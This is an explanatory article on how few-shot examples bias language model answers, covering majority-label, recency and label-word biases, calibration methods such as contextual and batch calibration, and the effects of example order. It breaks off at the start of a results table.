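# Systematic biases introduced by few-shot examples in language model prompts

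## How a few-shot prompt works and what counts as a bias

A few-shot prompt gives a language model several solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved case for the model to complete. For instance, a user who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative writes out a few reviews with their labels, adds a new review without one, and lets the model continue the text. The examples convey the task without further training. Features of the examples that the user may not have considered, such as how many are positive or which one comes last, can also push the model towards particular answers or styles. Researchers have documented such effects since at least 2021.

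*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set out the vocabulary for few-shot prompting and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt for GPT-3 typically held between 10 and 100, as many as would fit. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the model's weights and usually needs thousands of examples. A few-shot prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any adaptation happens while the model processes the text, which Brown and colleagues called in-context learning.

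Few-shot prompting is still in everyday use. Most tests of factual knowledge in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on a new model, put five examples in the prompt. Anthropic's guide for Claude users, *Prompting best practices*, recommends examples as a reliable way to steer format, tone and structure.

### The parts of a prompt and the reading of an answer

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a complete two-shot prompt for sorting film reviews:

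```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are the examples, each an input with its answer. In a classification task like this one, the answer is a label from a short fixed list. The last line holds the test input, "Amazing.", with the label missing. The words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" and the line breaks are part of the template, the fixed format used for every case. Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 other templates for the same task, some as questions and answers, others as conversations or imitation web pages. This prompt has no instruction, but a writer could add one at the top, such as "Decide whether each review is positive or negative".

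Whoever writes the prompt also has to choose an order for the examples. Two examples allow two orders, and four allow 24. The order can matter because a language model processes text from left to right, so the same examples in a different order are a different input.

Even two lines like these carry several kinds of information. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguish four: the pairing of each input with its label, the kind of text the inputs come from, the set of labels that occur, and the format in which a label follows an input. People who write examples mostly think about the pairing, but the examples also convey the other three.

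To get an answer, the experimenter looks at what the model computes after the final "Sentiment:". For any text, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It might give "Positive" 30%, "Negative" 10%, and spread the remaining 60% over thousands of continuations that are no use here. The experimenter ignores those, compares the two label words, and takes the larger. Rescaled so that they add up to one, the probabilities in this invented case are 75% and 25%, and the answer is "Positive". In the notation of Min and colleagues, the prediction is the label y, out of the permitted set, for which

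P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

is greatest. Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs of the k examples, y₁ to yₖ are their labels, and x is the test input. A zero-shot prediction drops the examples and uses P(y | x). Some label words span more than one token, and then the experimenter multiplies the probabilities of the pieces.

Since the model chooses the label with the highest probability, anything that makes the word "Positive" more probable can affect the choice, even if it has nothing to do with the review. Users of commercial systems seldom see this comparison. For classification, Anthropic now points developers to features that restrict the response to a list of valid labels. This guarantees a valid label but doesn't correct the model's bias toward particular labels on the list.

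### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training, often with human ratings of its responses, that makes it follow requests. A base model treats a few-shot prompt as an unfinished document and continues the pattern in the examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. It also attributes a particular gain in zero-shot ability to training on human feedback. A tuned model can often do a task without examples because it responds to the request.

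Much of the early evidence on few-shot prompts comes from base models. Min and colleagues, for example, chose the base version of GPT-3 over the instruction-tuned one. Such results may not hold for a present-day assistant, so they need to be checked on one first. Yandex publishes separate test protocols for base and instruction-tuned models.

In a small experiment, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*) compared telling a model how often a coin lands on heads with showing it example flips. They first stated the coin's frequency of heads in the prompt and measured the probabilities the model gave to "heads" and "tails" on the next flip. Base models generally put 60% to 80% on heads, whatever the stated frequency. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated frequency was 0% or 100%, but still leaned towards heads. When the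 prompt listed actual flips instead, three flips were enough to improve both kinds of model's estimates considerably, but even a hundred did not bring them fully to the true proportion.

### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an influential explanation for why a model trained to continue text can pick up a task from a handful of examples. Documents tend to follow consistent patterns. A page of short biographies, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model has to infer what kind of page it is processing to predict the next word well. A few-shot prompt uses the same ability. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although the prompt doesn't state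 that the task is to give nationalities.

With a list of possible rules in place of Xie and colleagues' continuous range of "concepts", the idea comes to this:

p(y | x, D) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) · p(h | D)

The left side is the probability of answer y, given the test input x and the examples D. On the right, h is a rule that might connect inputs with answers, p(y | x, h) is the probability of y if h applies, and p(h | D) is the credibility of h given the examples. The sum Σₕ covers all candidate rules, so the prediction is an average of the rules' predictions, weighted by their credibility. By Bayes' rule, p(h | D) is proportional to p(h), the credibility of the rule before any examples, multiplied by p(D | h), the probability that the rule would have produced these examples.

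The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are only two rules, "continue with the nationality" and "continue with the occupation", and the occupation rule starts out four times as probable. Suppose also that a line like "Albert Einstein was German" is ten times as probable under the nationality rule. One such line changes the odds in favor of the nationality rule from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4. A second changes them to 100 to 4, which is a probability of about 96%. Suppose the probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" is 90% under the nationality rule and zero under the occupation rule. The overall probability of "Polish" then rises from 18% with no examples to about 87% with two.

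Xie and colleagues proved that prediction of this kind reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, but only under conditions that real prompts may not meet. The task must be among those in the training documents. Each example must also carry enough signal to outweigh the prompt's unnatural structure, since a real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They then trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. The networks learned from examples as the theory predicts, but failed on concepts absent from the training data. In some settings, the networks did worse with a few examples than with none, which Xie and colleagues tentatively attributed to the distracting structure of the prompt.

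Evidence for the formula from full-sized models is mixed but encouraging on the whole. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 examples with answers in the character of, say, a narcissist. They modelled the odds of an in-character answer as a starting value combined with evidence from the examples. Their predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at r = 0.98 on data left out of the fitting. This is a very close fit, but the formula has adjustable constants. The left-out data also differed from the rest only in the strength of a separate intervention on the model's internal activations, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the formula would work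 on other tasks. In addition, the evidence in their formula grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas in a textbook calculation with independent examples it would grow in proportion.

Gupta and colleagues found something similar with coin flips. Every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips, and they traced most of the remaining error to this bad starting point, while the models' updating was roughly sound. They were describing the models' predictions and did not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* makes the same distinction, noting that training can produce a shortcut that approximates the result of Bayes' rule without working through the rule. The formula is therefore best used to assess a model's behaviour, and how the network produces that behaviour is a separate question.

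### Bias as an unintended tilt

Here, a bias is a systematic tilt in a model's answers that the prompt's author did not intend. "Systematic" means that the tilt persists over many test inputs, unlike an isolated mistake. The tilt may favour a label, a feature of the input, or a style of writing. Because the definition depends on the author's intent, the same behaviour can be a bias in one prompt and the desired result in another.

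Zhao and colleagues replaced "Amazing." in the film prompt above with "N/A", which gives the model nothing to judge. The probability should have been split evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. They compare this bias to the error of a scale that needs zeroing before use. The bias depends on the prompt, so changing the examples, their order or the template would change it.

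In the formula, a tilt can come from p(h), the starting credibilities, or from the evidence. The starting credibilities come from training, and the examples may be too few to overcome them, as with the preference for heads in the coin experiments. To see how the evidence can produce a tilt, suppose an author picks four reviews at random and three happen to be positive. A model with no prior idea of how common positive reviews are could reasonably treat the four labels as a sample. The standard calculation, which Gupta and colleagues use for coins, starts from one imaginary case of each outcome and adds the observed ones, giving (1 + 3) / (2 + 4), or 67% positive. If only half of the reviews still to come are positive, the model will lean too far toward positive on the doubtful ones. This is a bias by the definition just given, although the inference is hard to fault.

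The remedy for a bias depends on whether the model misread its evidence or correctly read evidence that was misleading. A better model might correct a misreading, but it may follow misleading evidence even more faithfully, so the remedy in that case has to be different examples or an added instruction. It is often hard to tell which kind of bias is present. Gupta and colleagues found that their models gave older coin flips less weight than recent ones. This is good practice for a coin whose odds change halfway through, as they did in that test. There is no reason to do it for a list of film reviews in arbitrary order, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the order is arbitrary.

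### What instructions leave open

People add examples to prompts because instructions in ordinary language leave much unsaid. Brown and colleagues mention that a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash can be clearly worded and still not specify which columns the table should have. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For example, a detailed prompt for a travel adviser may set the tone and forbid bookings but never mention visas.

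The researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and tested models with about half of them stated. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This was far more common for formatting requirements than for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, and newer models may handle longer lists better. However, no model is guaranteed to fill in the requirements a prompt's author leaves out the way the author would have wanted.

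Examples are the standard remedy for ambiguous instructions. An older Anthropic guide, *multishot prompting*, recommends them because they "reduce misinterpretation of instructions". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* likewise advises developers to use them to narrow the model's focus, but warns that models may pick up unintended patterns if clear instructions do not accompany the examples. Examples can still leave the task ambiguous, since two rules may fit them equally well, and they can add things nobody asked for.

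An illustration from Google Cloud shows how easily an example can introduce an unintended addition. A developer prompts a model to extract the technical specifications from a line of text about a telephone in a structured format, and the output lists network, memory, processor, storage and colour under capitalised names. The developer wants lowercase names, so they add one example, about a wireless router, that uses them. The new output has lowercase names, but it also begins with a new entry, "product", containing the telephone's name, because the router example had a "product" entry.

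## Three answer biases in GPT-3's prompts, and the calibration fix

GPT-3's accuracy on a single task could vary widely from one few-shot prompt to another. Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to three biases. The model tended to favour the answer that occurred most often among the examples (majority-label bias), answers near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and words that were frequent in its training text (common-token bias). The examples cause the first two. Common-token bias exists even without examples, although choosing different label words can change its effect.

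### The biases in GPT-3's answers

Most of the measurements come from a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, much smaller than the 175-billion version. Zhao and colleagues gave it four-example prompts for SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and varied the number of positive examples and the order of the examples. For each prompt, they counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, which an accurate model would do about half the time. When one label was more common among the examples, GPT-3 usually predicted that label much more than half the time. A model that answers "Positive" 80% of the time on a balanced test set must be wrong on at least 30% of the sentences.

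A prompt with one example is the extreme case, because its only label is also the majority label. This helps explain why adding a first example sometimes lowered GPT-3's accuracy. On DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and the model frequently repeated the topic of that example.

The same thing happened on a task without a fixed list of labels. LAMA is a set of factual statements with the last word missing, such as "Obama was born in". With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the examples. Different statements can share an answer, but a perfect model would have repeated one only 24.7% of the time. At least a quarter of all the model's answers were therefore wrong repeats.

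Recency bias appeared even when the labels were balanced. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". After three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. If it had treated those four labels as a random sample, it would have leaned towards "Positive".

On LAMA, Zhao and colleagues broke the repeats down by position. The model repeated the answers of the first to fourth examples at rates of 20.7%, 19.8%, 29.9% and 26.8%. The third answer came up most often, but it was also correct most often. Subtracting the rate at which each answer was actually right leaves an excess of 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points. The later two examples thus had a clearly stronger pull than the first two, though the increase was not smooth. (Recency is only part of the effect of order, which can change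 accuracy in ways that the last label does not predict.)

The clearest evidence for common-token bias comes from DBPedia, with no examples in the prompt. The dataset's 14 topics are equally common, yet GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often the model predicted a topic correlated with how often the label word appears in Google's Ngrams counts (r = 0.67), which Zhao and colleagues call a moderate correlation. This accounts for a little under half of the variation, over only 14 words, so word frequency is at best a partial explanation. On LAMA, the model also tended to produce common names such as "America" when a rarer one was correct.

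Zhao and colleagues found that the biases typically shifted all the probabilities in one direction, which makes them easier to correct than if they scrambled the model's judgements. For one SST-2 prompt, they plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 test sentences. The model was far too confident in "Positive", so it misclassified many negative sentences at the usual cut-off of 50%. Raising the cut-off to 68%, without changing the probabilities, gave 94% accuracy on the validation set. The model had separated positive from negative reviews quite well, and most of its errors came from the position of the cut-off.

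### Contextual calibration step by step

To find the best cut-off directly, one needs a good number of labelled cases, and people often use few-shot prompts precisely because they have few. Contextual calibration, the method Zhao and colleagues proposed, estimates the shift without labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt's examples, order and template, and put a text without content, such as "N/A", in place of the test input.
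2. Read the probability of each label and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. These are the baseline scores.
3. Do the same for a real test input, and divide each label's score by that label's baseline.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

In symbols, the answer is the label y with the greatest value of

P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)

where x is the test input and C is everything in the prompt before it. Zhao and colleagues write this as the multiplication of the score vector by a diagonal matrix whose entries are one over the baseline scores. The two forms pick the same label.

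In the two-example film prompt, "N/A" scored 0.618 for "Positive", which leaves 0.382 for "Negative". Without calibration, a hypothetical review that scores 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative" is labelled "Positive". Calibration divides each score by the "N/A" score for the same label, which gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". The review scored lower on "Positive" than a text with no content, so relative to that baseline its content counts as evidence for "Negative". A review that scored 0.70 and 0.30 would come out at 1.13 and 0.79 and stay "Positive". With two labels, calibrating this prompt amounts to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

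This calibration assumes that every label should get the same score on an empty input. That is reasonable for SST-2, where half the sentences are positive. But if three quarters of a shop's reviews are positive, some bias towards "Positive" improves the answers on ambiguous reviews, and calibration removes that bias.

The choice of empty text also affects accuracy. In a one-example test on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration. Calibrating with the word "the" as the baseline input raised it to 69.1%, "N/A" to 74.2%, and a string of random letters to 79.3%. No single text was best in all cases, so Zhao and colleagues averaged the baselines from "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder word, which gave 79.0% on this test.

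They then ran the method on several datasets, with five random sets of examples for each. These are the average accuracies with four examples, in percent:

| Task | 2.7B model, before | 2.7B model, after | 175B model, before | 175B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Encyclopaedia topics (DBPedia) | 61.0 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
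| Facts (LAMA) | 35.8 | 37.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

The gains from calibration varied widely. Both models improved most on the news task. On film reviews, the smaller model gained about 21 points, while the larger one had little room to improve. On LAMA, calibration made almost no difference, although the smaller model got only about a third of the answers right. On the news task, calibration also made the choice of examples matter much less. The 175-billion-parameter model's standard deviation across the five sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. A correction fitted to labelled validation data was only slightly better on this task than the one from empty inputs.

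Some of the largest gains came with no examples in the prompt. On DBPedia, the 175-billion-parameter model's zero-shot accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. Majority-label and recency bias both come from the examples, so they can't explain that gain. Calibration corrects shifts caused by the examples, the template or the label words, so an improvement after calibration doesn't by itself show that the examples caused the problem.

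### Baselines that are not free of content

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) later found that "N/A" is not fully neutral. When they used it to calibrate GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the corrected answers on sentiment tasks tilted towards "positive". Since the method divides by the baseline, this tilt implies that "N/A" had scored too low on "positive". Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's overall results.

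Fei and colleagues also described domain-label bias, in which the general vocabulary of a dataset pushes the model towards one answer. Testing with "N/A" cannot reveal this bias. In one experiment, GPT-J had to label tweets "neutral" or "hate", and about half of the tweets were hateful. It showed no preference for either label when given random English words, but when given random words from the tweets, it scored "hate" at 0.95 and "neutral" at 0.05. Those words came from harmless tweets as well as hateful ones. Fei and colleagues also give the example of a model that sorts medical descriptions into "sick" and "healthy", where ordinary medical words would favour "sick" whatever the patient's condition.

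Their remedy, domain-context calibration, changes only the text in the first step. The experimenter pools the words of the unlabelled test inputs, randomly draws as many as an average input contains, and puts them where the test input would go. The baseline is the average of the scores from 20 such draws. On three tweet datasets with eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average F1 score (an accuracy measure that here gives each label equal weight) rose from 50.8 to 64.2 with domain-context calibration and fell to 48.4 with contextual calibration.

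Calibrating with "N/A" or random words can fail when the input consists of two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined tasks such as QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, which may bias the model towards judging that the sentence answers the question. The baseline then partly measures the effect of the match, which distorts the correction. Zhou and colleagues suspect that random words also create accidental relations between the two texts. With one example per label, PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of a Google model, scored 81.2% on QNLI. Contextual calibration reduced this to 56.9% and domain-context calibration to 65.6%.

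Their alternative, batch calibration, averages the model's scores over a batch of real test inputs instead of artificial ones, then subtracts that average from each score. It reached 82.5% on QNLI. Over 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough to estimate the correction.

The method assumes that those inputs are roughly balanced between positive and negative. Suppose each review's score is the log odds of "Positive", so that a score above zero means a positive answer, and four reviews score 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting their mean of 1.0 gives 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8, which changes the last two answers to negative. This helps if those two reviews really are negative, but it creates two errors if all four are positive. The unlabelled scores alone can't show whether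 the model is biased or the batch happens to be full of positive reviews.

A modest number of labelled cases removes this ambiguity. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages each answer's score over about 100 labelled questions, chosen so that each answer is correct equally often, and subtracts that average from the scores on other questions. The paper compares this method with contextual calibration and batch calibration on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, using two examples in the prompt. On yes-no questions about short stories, accuracy was 59.0% before correction. Contextual calibration added 11.8 points, batch calibration 26.5 and RBCorr 28.9. On four-choice knowledge questions, where the uncorrected answers were already fairly balanced, neither batch calibration nor RBCorr changed accuracy by more than a point, but contextual calibration lowered it by between 9.5 and 14 points.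 On the social-science questions, contextual calibration also created a bias where there had been almost none. The share of answers that would have to change for the four options to come up equally often rose from about 4% to about 39%.

### Labels of different lengths

All of these methods work most naturally when each label is one token. Longer labels introduce another bias, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B heavily over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" when it sorted questions into topics without examples.

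The obvious fix is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the n-th root of their product for a label of n tokens. This removes the penalty for length but can favor long labels. Suppose the model is given a question about medicine and assigns "Health" a probability of 0.30. For "Business & Finance", it assigns 0.05 to "Business", but the remaining tokens are easy to predict from the first, so "&" gets 0.9 and "Finance" gets 0.99. The product is about 0.045, well below 0.30, but its cube root is about 0.35. The wrong label wins because the two predictable tokens raise the average, even though they provide no evidence about the answer.

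Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore normalise first and then calibrate. They compute the same geometric means for content-free inputs and divide the original scores by them. If "Business & Finance" also scores 0.35 on an empty input, its corrected score is 1. If "Health" scores 0.10 there, its corrected score is 3, and the right label has the highest score again. With five examples in the prompt, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score over eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5.

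Ordinary contextual calibration performed very poorly when applied to whole labels, averaging 15.4 and scoring only 0.1 on a dataset of 77 kinds of banking query. A long label has a tiny baseline probability, and dividing by it produces a huge corrected score, so the corrected answers are long labels almost regardless of the input. The combined method did worse than the raw probabilities on two datasets with only four and five labels, where the five examples already showed the model every label. The correction lowered the F1 score by 5.8 and 4.1 points on these datasets.

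### How strong the biases are in later models

Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023) skewed the labels in prompts for open models in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, one of the first follow-ups to the GPT-3 experiments. The effect varied widely by model and task, and some models were about 90% robust by the researchers' measure. Model size and more detailed instructions both affected robustness. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models in several sizes, repeats the four-example SST-2 test and finds a weaker link between the majority label and the model's answer in larger and instruction-tuned models. Bhatt and Ivanova saw the same tendency in the general answer preferences of 12 open models.

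*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks and measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across the labels. Its measure is the standard deviation of the per-label accuracies divided by the overall accuracy. With two examples or fewer, this was around 0.9 for base models and at least 0.6 for all ten models. Eight examples brought it down to about 0.4, and more examples hardly helped. A model with 70% accuracy on two equally common labels would score 0.4 if it got 98% of one label right and 42% of the other. Examples therefore reduced bias overall in these tests, though a lot remained and examples are also a source of bias.

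Reif and Schwartz also measured bias as the distance between the model's average probabilities and an even split. By this measure, instruction-tuned models were often more biased than the base models they came from. Whether tuning appears to reduce label bias therefore depends on whether one measures the model's answers or the probabilities behind them. In their tests, contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all and made instruction-tuned models substantially more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples.

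Commercial models showed majority-label bias too, at least in 2024 versions. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to diagnose new medical images after showing them diagnosed examples. They kept the number of examples constant and varied the share with a positive diagnosis. As that share rose, the share of positive predictions rose too, mostly in a nearly straight line. The models also picked up differences between groups of patients. When malignant skin lesions were more common among the examples for one skin tone than for another, the predictions for the two groups diverged by up to 30 percentage points.

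Evidence for recency bias in later models is more mixed. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the last example strongly influenced yes-or-no answers to political questions, whether the researchers shuffled the examples or removed some. But Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found the reverse when they alternated "true" and "false" as labels in prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With an odd number of examples, "true" was both the majority label and the last one, so GPT-3's majority label and recency biases would both predict more "true" answers. Yet at ten or more examples, Llama answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time after an even number and only 28% to 44% after an odd number. Guo and Yuan offer no settled explanation, but their result means one can't assume that a model will always favor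 the last label.

Guo and Yuan also found evidence against the common-token account. They kept the SST-2 sentences and changed only the label words. With eight balanced, alternating examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "positive" for 91% of the test sentences when the labels were "positive" and "negative", and "strong" for 59% when they were "strong" and "weak". The choice of words clearly matters, but when one label word was at least two and a half times as frequent as the other, the bias favored the more frequent word in only 7 of 14 cases, the rate expected by chance. A model's preference before it saw any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of the bias in 33 of 45 cases across five models and 20 pairs of words. It seems safer to describe the bias as a preference for certain label words, and to measure that preference rather than infer it from word counts.

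These results call for some caution. Llama's accuracy with "positive" and "negative" was close to chance, whereas the largest version of GPT-3 reached 95.6% on SST-2 with eight examples in 2021. Guo and Yuan also used only one template, and another wording might have produced much less bias. Still, the results show that balanced examples do not guarantee balanced answers.

### What calibration cannot repair

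Calibration shifts the cut-off between labels but doesn't change how the model ranks the inputs. If a model gives a negative review a higher score for "Positive" than it gives a positive review, no cut-off classifies both correctly. Calibration also can't correct a bias that depends on the input. For example, if a prompt's examples lead the model to favour "Positive" for long reviews and "Negative" for short ones, the two biases may cancel out on average, leaving no overall shift to correct.

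Guo and Yuan examined 45 extreme cases, combinations of model and label words in which the model gave nearly the same answer to every input. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration restored an even split of answers in all 45, but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores left after correction contained no useful information about the input, so the answers were balanced but useless. An even split is therefore a poor test of whether calibration has worked.

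In another application, calibration didn't even restore the balance. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, used two open models to flag faults in computer logs, half of which contained a fault. With two fixed examples in the prompt, the share of logs flagged fell as low as 1.6% on one dataset. In a separate test based on probabilities, they counted a model-dataset pair as lopsided if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the logs. With the fixed examples, six of eight pairs were lopsided before correction, five after contextual calibration and six after batch calibration. Subtracting an average can leave answers this uneven because a few extreme scores can pull the average away from most of the cases.

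Changing the examples did work. When Patel and colleagues gave each log its own three examples, chosen from similar past incidents, none of the eight combinations was lopsided. Contextual calibration then made two of them lopsided again. Similar incidents give the model information about the log, which a fixed correction to the scores cannot do.

Choosing new examples for every input also makes calibration more laborious, because the baseline applies to only one prompt and has to be measured again whenever the prompt changes. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a separate estimate for each query can take too much computation, while a shared one misses the differences between prompts. Bhatt and Ivanova tested how well corrections transfer, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit in both bias and accuracy. Corrections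 taken from another model or another prompt format succeeded about 10% of the time, and those from another dataset about 22%.

All these methods also need the probabilities of the labels, and many commercial services return only text. For this reason, Xu and colleagues had to extract their models' diagnoses from written answers. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that calibration methods generally require a finite set of labels, so they don't apply to free text. Zhao and colleagues did calibrate short factual answers by correcting only the first token, but the gains were small at best once the prompt held four examples. Correcting the first token does little for an essay or a program, where the examples may influence the whole output.

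Someone who can't see the model's probabilities can still choose the examples. Xu and colleagues advise developers to match each label's share of the prompt examples to its share of the cases the model will face, both overall and within each group of patients. This makes use of the model's sensitivity to proportions, but it requires a reasonable estimate of the true proportions and doesn't specify which example should come last.

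## The same examples in a different order

In 2021, reordering the four example film reviews in a prompt could change a model's accuracy in labelling new reviews from almost that of a specially trained classifier to no better than chance. In models from 2024 and 2025, reordering the examples typically changes accuracy by about two percentage points, although accuracy still varies far more for a few combinations of model and task.

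### All 24 orders of four reviews

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known experiment on order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They drew four sentences from SST-2, two positive and two negative, and tested all 24 orders on GPT-2 models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 models with 2.7 to 175 billion. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance level. With a good order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 passed 90%, comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labelled sentences.

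Larger models were less sensitive to example order, but only on some tasks. Results from the largest GPT-3 model varied little on SST-2 but still varied widely on Subj, which involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

Lu and colleagues compared the six possible label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, and found none that worked well across models. This counts against a shared recency bias as the explanation for order effects. Reordering can change the last label, but a bias shared by all the models would have made the same patterns bad for each of them. Individual orders didn't carry over either. One order gave 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05. A prompt author who switches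 models therefore has to look for a good order again.

Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every sentence the same label. Contextual calibration is meant to correct this kind of bias. It raised accuracy considerably when Lu and colleagues tried it on two-example prompts, but the differences between orders remained large.

### Choosing an order without labelled data

With enough labelled reviews, one could test every order and keep the best. Lu and colleagues wanted a method for people who have only the four examples, so they used the model itself to produce test material:

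1. Write the prompt in each of the 24 orders and let the model continue it. Because the prompt is a list of labelled reviews, the continuation is an invented review with a label.
2. Discard the invented labels, which may be wrong, and pool the reviews.
3. Have the model label all the pooled reviews under each order.
4. Score each order by the entropy of the resulting answers, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

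Entropy here measures how evenly the answers are spread over the labels. If p(v) is the share of invented reviews that receive label v, the score is

E = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Suppose the model labels 24 invented reviews as positive or negative. An order that leads it to call 23 of them positive scores 0.25 (with logarithms to base 2), while one that leads to 13 positive and 11 negative answers scores almost 1, the maximum for two labels. Lu and colleagues call this score global entropy. They also tried a local version, which computes the entropy of the model's label probabilities for each review and averages the results. It gives low scores to orders that make the model nearly certain about every review.

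Choosing orders by global entropy improved results by 13% on average across eleven classification tasks, and choosing by local entropy improved them by 9.6%. These gains are relative, so a 13% gain on an accuracy of 60% is about 8 points. On SST-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, close to the 86.1% for the four orders that did best on the validation data. The largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9% because its accuracy hardly varied with order. A few results got worse. For example, the smallest GPT-2 fell from 49.2% to 46.1% on sorting questions by type.

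The method never checks whether an answer is right, so a model that labelled the invented reviews at random would get a nearly perfect score. It works because bad orders often produce one-sided answers. It shares a weakness with batch calibration. When one label is rare, it may prefer an order that makes the model use that label too often.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Changing which examples are used also affects accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this effect with that of reordering the examples, on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of examples and tested each set in ten orders on the same 500 test items. The classification prompts contained two examples per label, for a total of 8 to 28, and the mathematics prompts contained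 eight.

"The same order" needs a definition when the examples differ. Li and colleagues first sorted every set alphabetically (within each label, for classification) and then applied the same ten rearrangements to all of them. The result is a table of 100 accuracies, in which aᵢⱼ is the accuracy of set i in order j. Their two measures are averages of standard deviations, one along the rows and one down the columns:

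order sensitivity = average over sets i of sd(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ₁₀)

selection sensitivity = average over orders j of sd(a₁ⱼ, …, a₁₀ⱼ)

Over all models and tasks, order sensitivity was 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225. In other words, a typical reordering moved accuracy about two percentage points away from the average, or ten questions out of 500, and a typical change of examples moved it only slightly more. These are the values for some of the models, in percentage points, with the ratio of selection to order:

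| Model | Order | Selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
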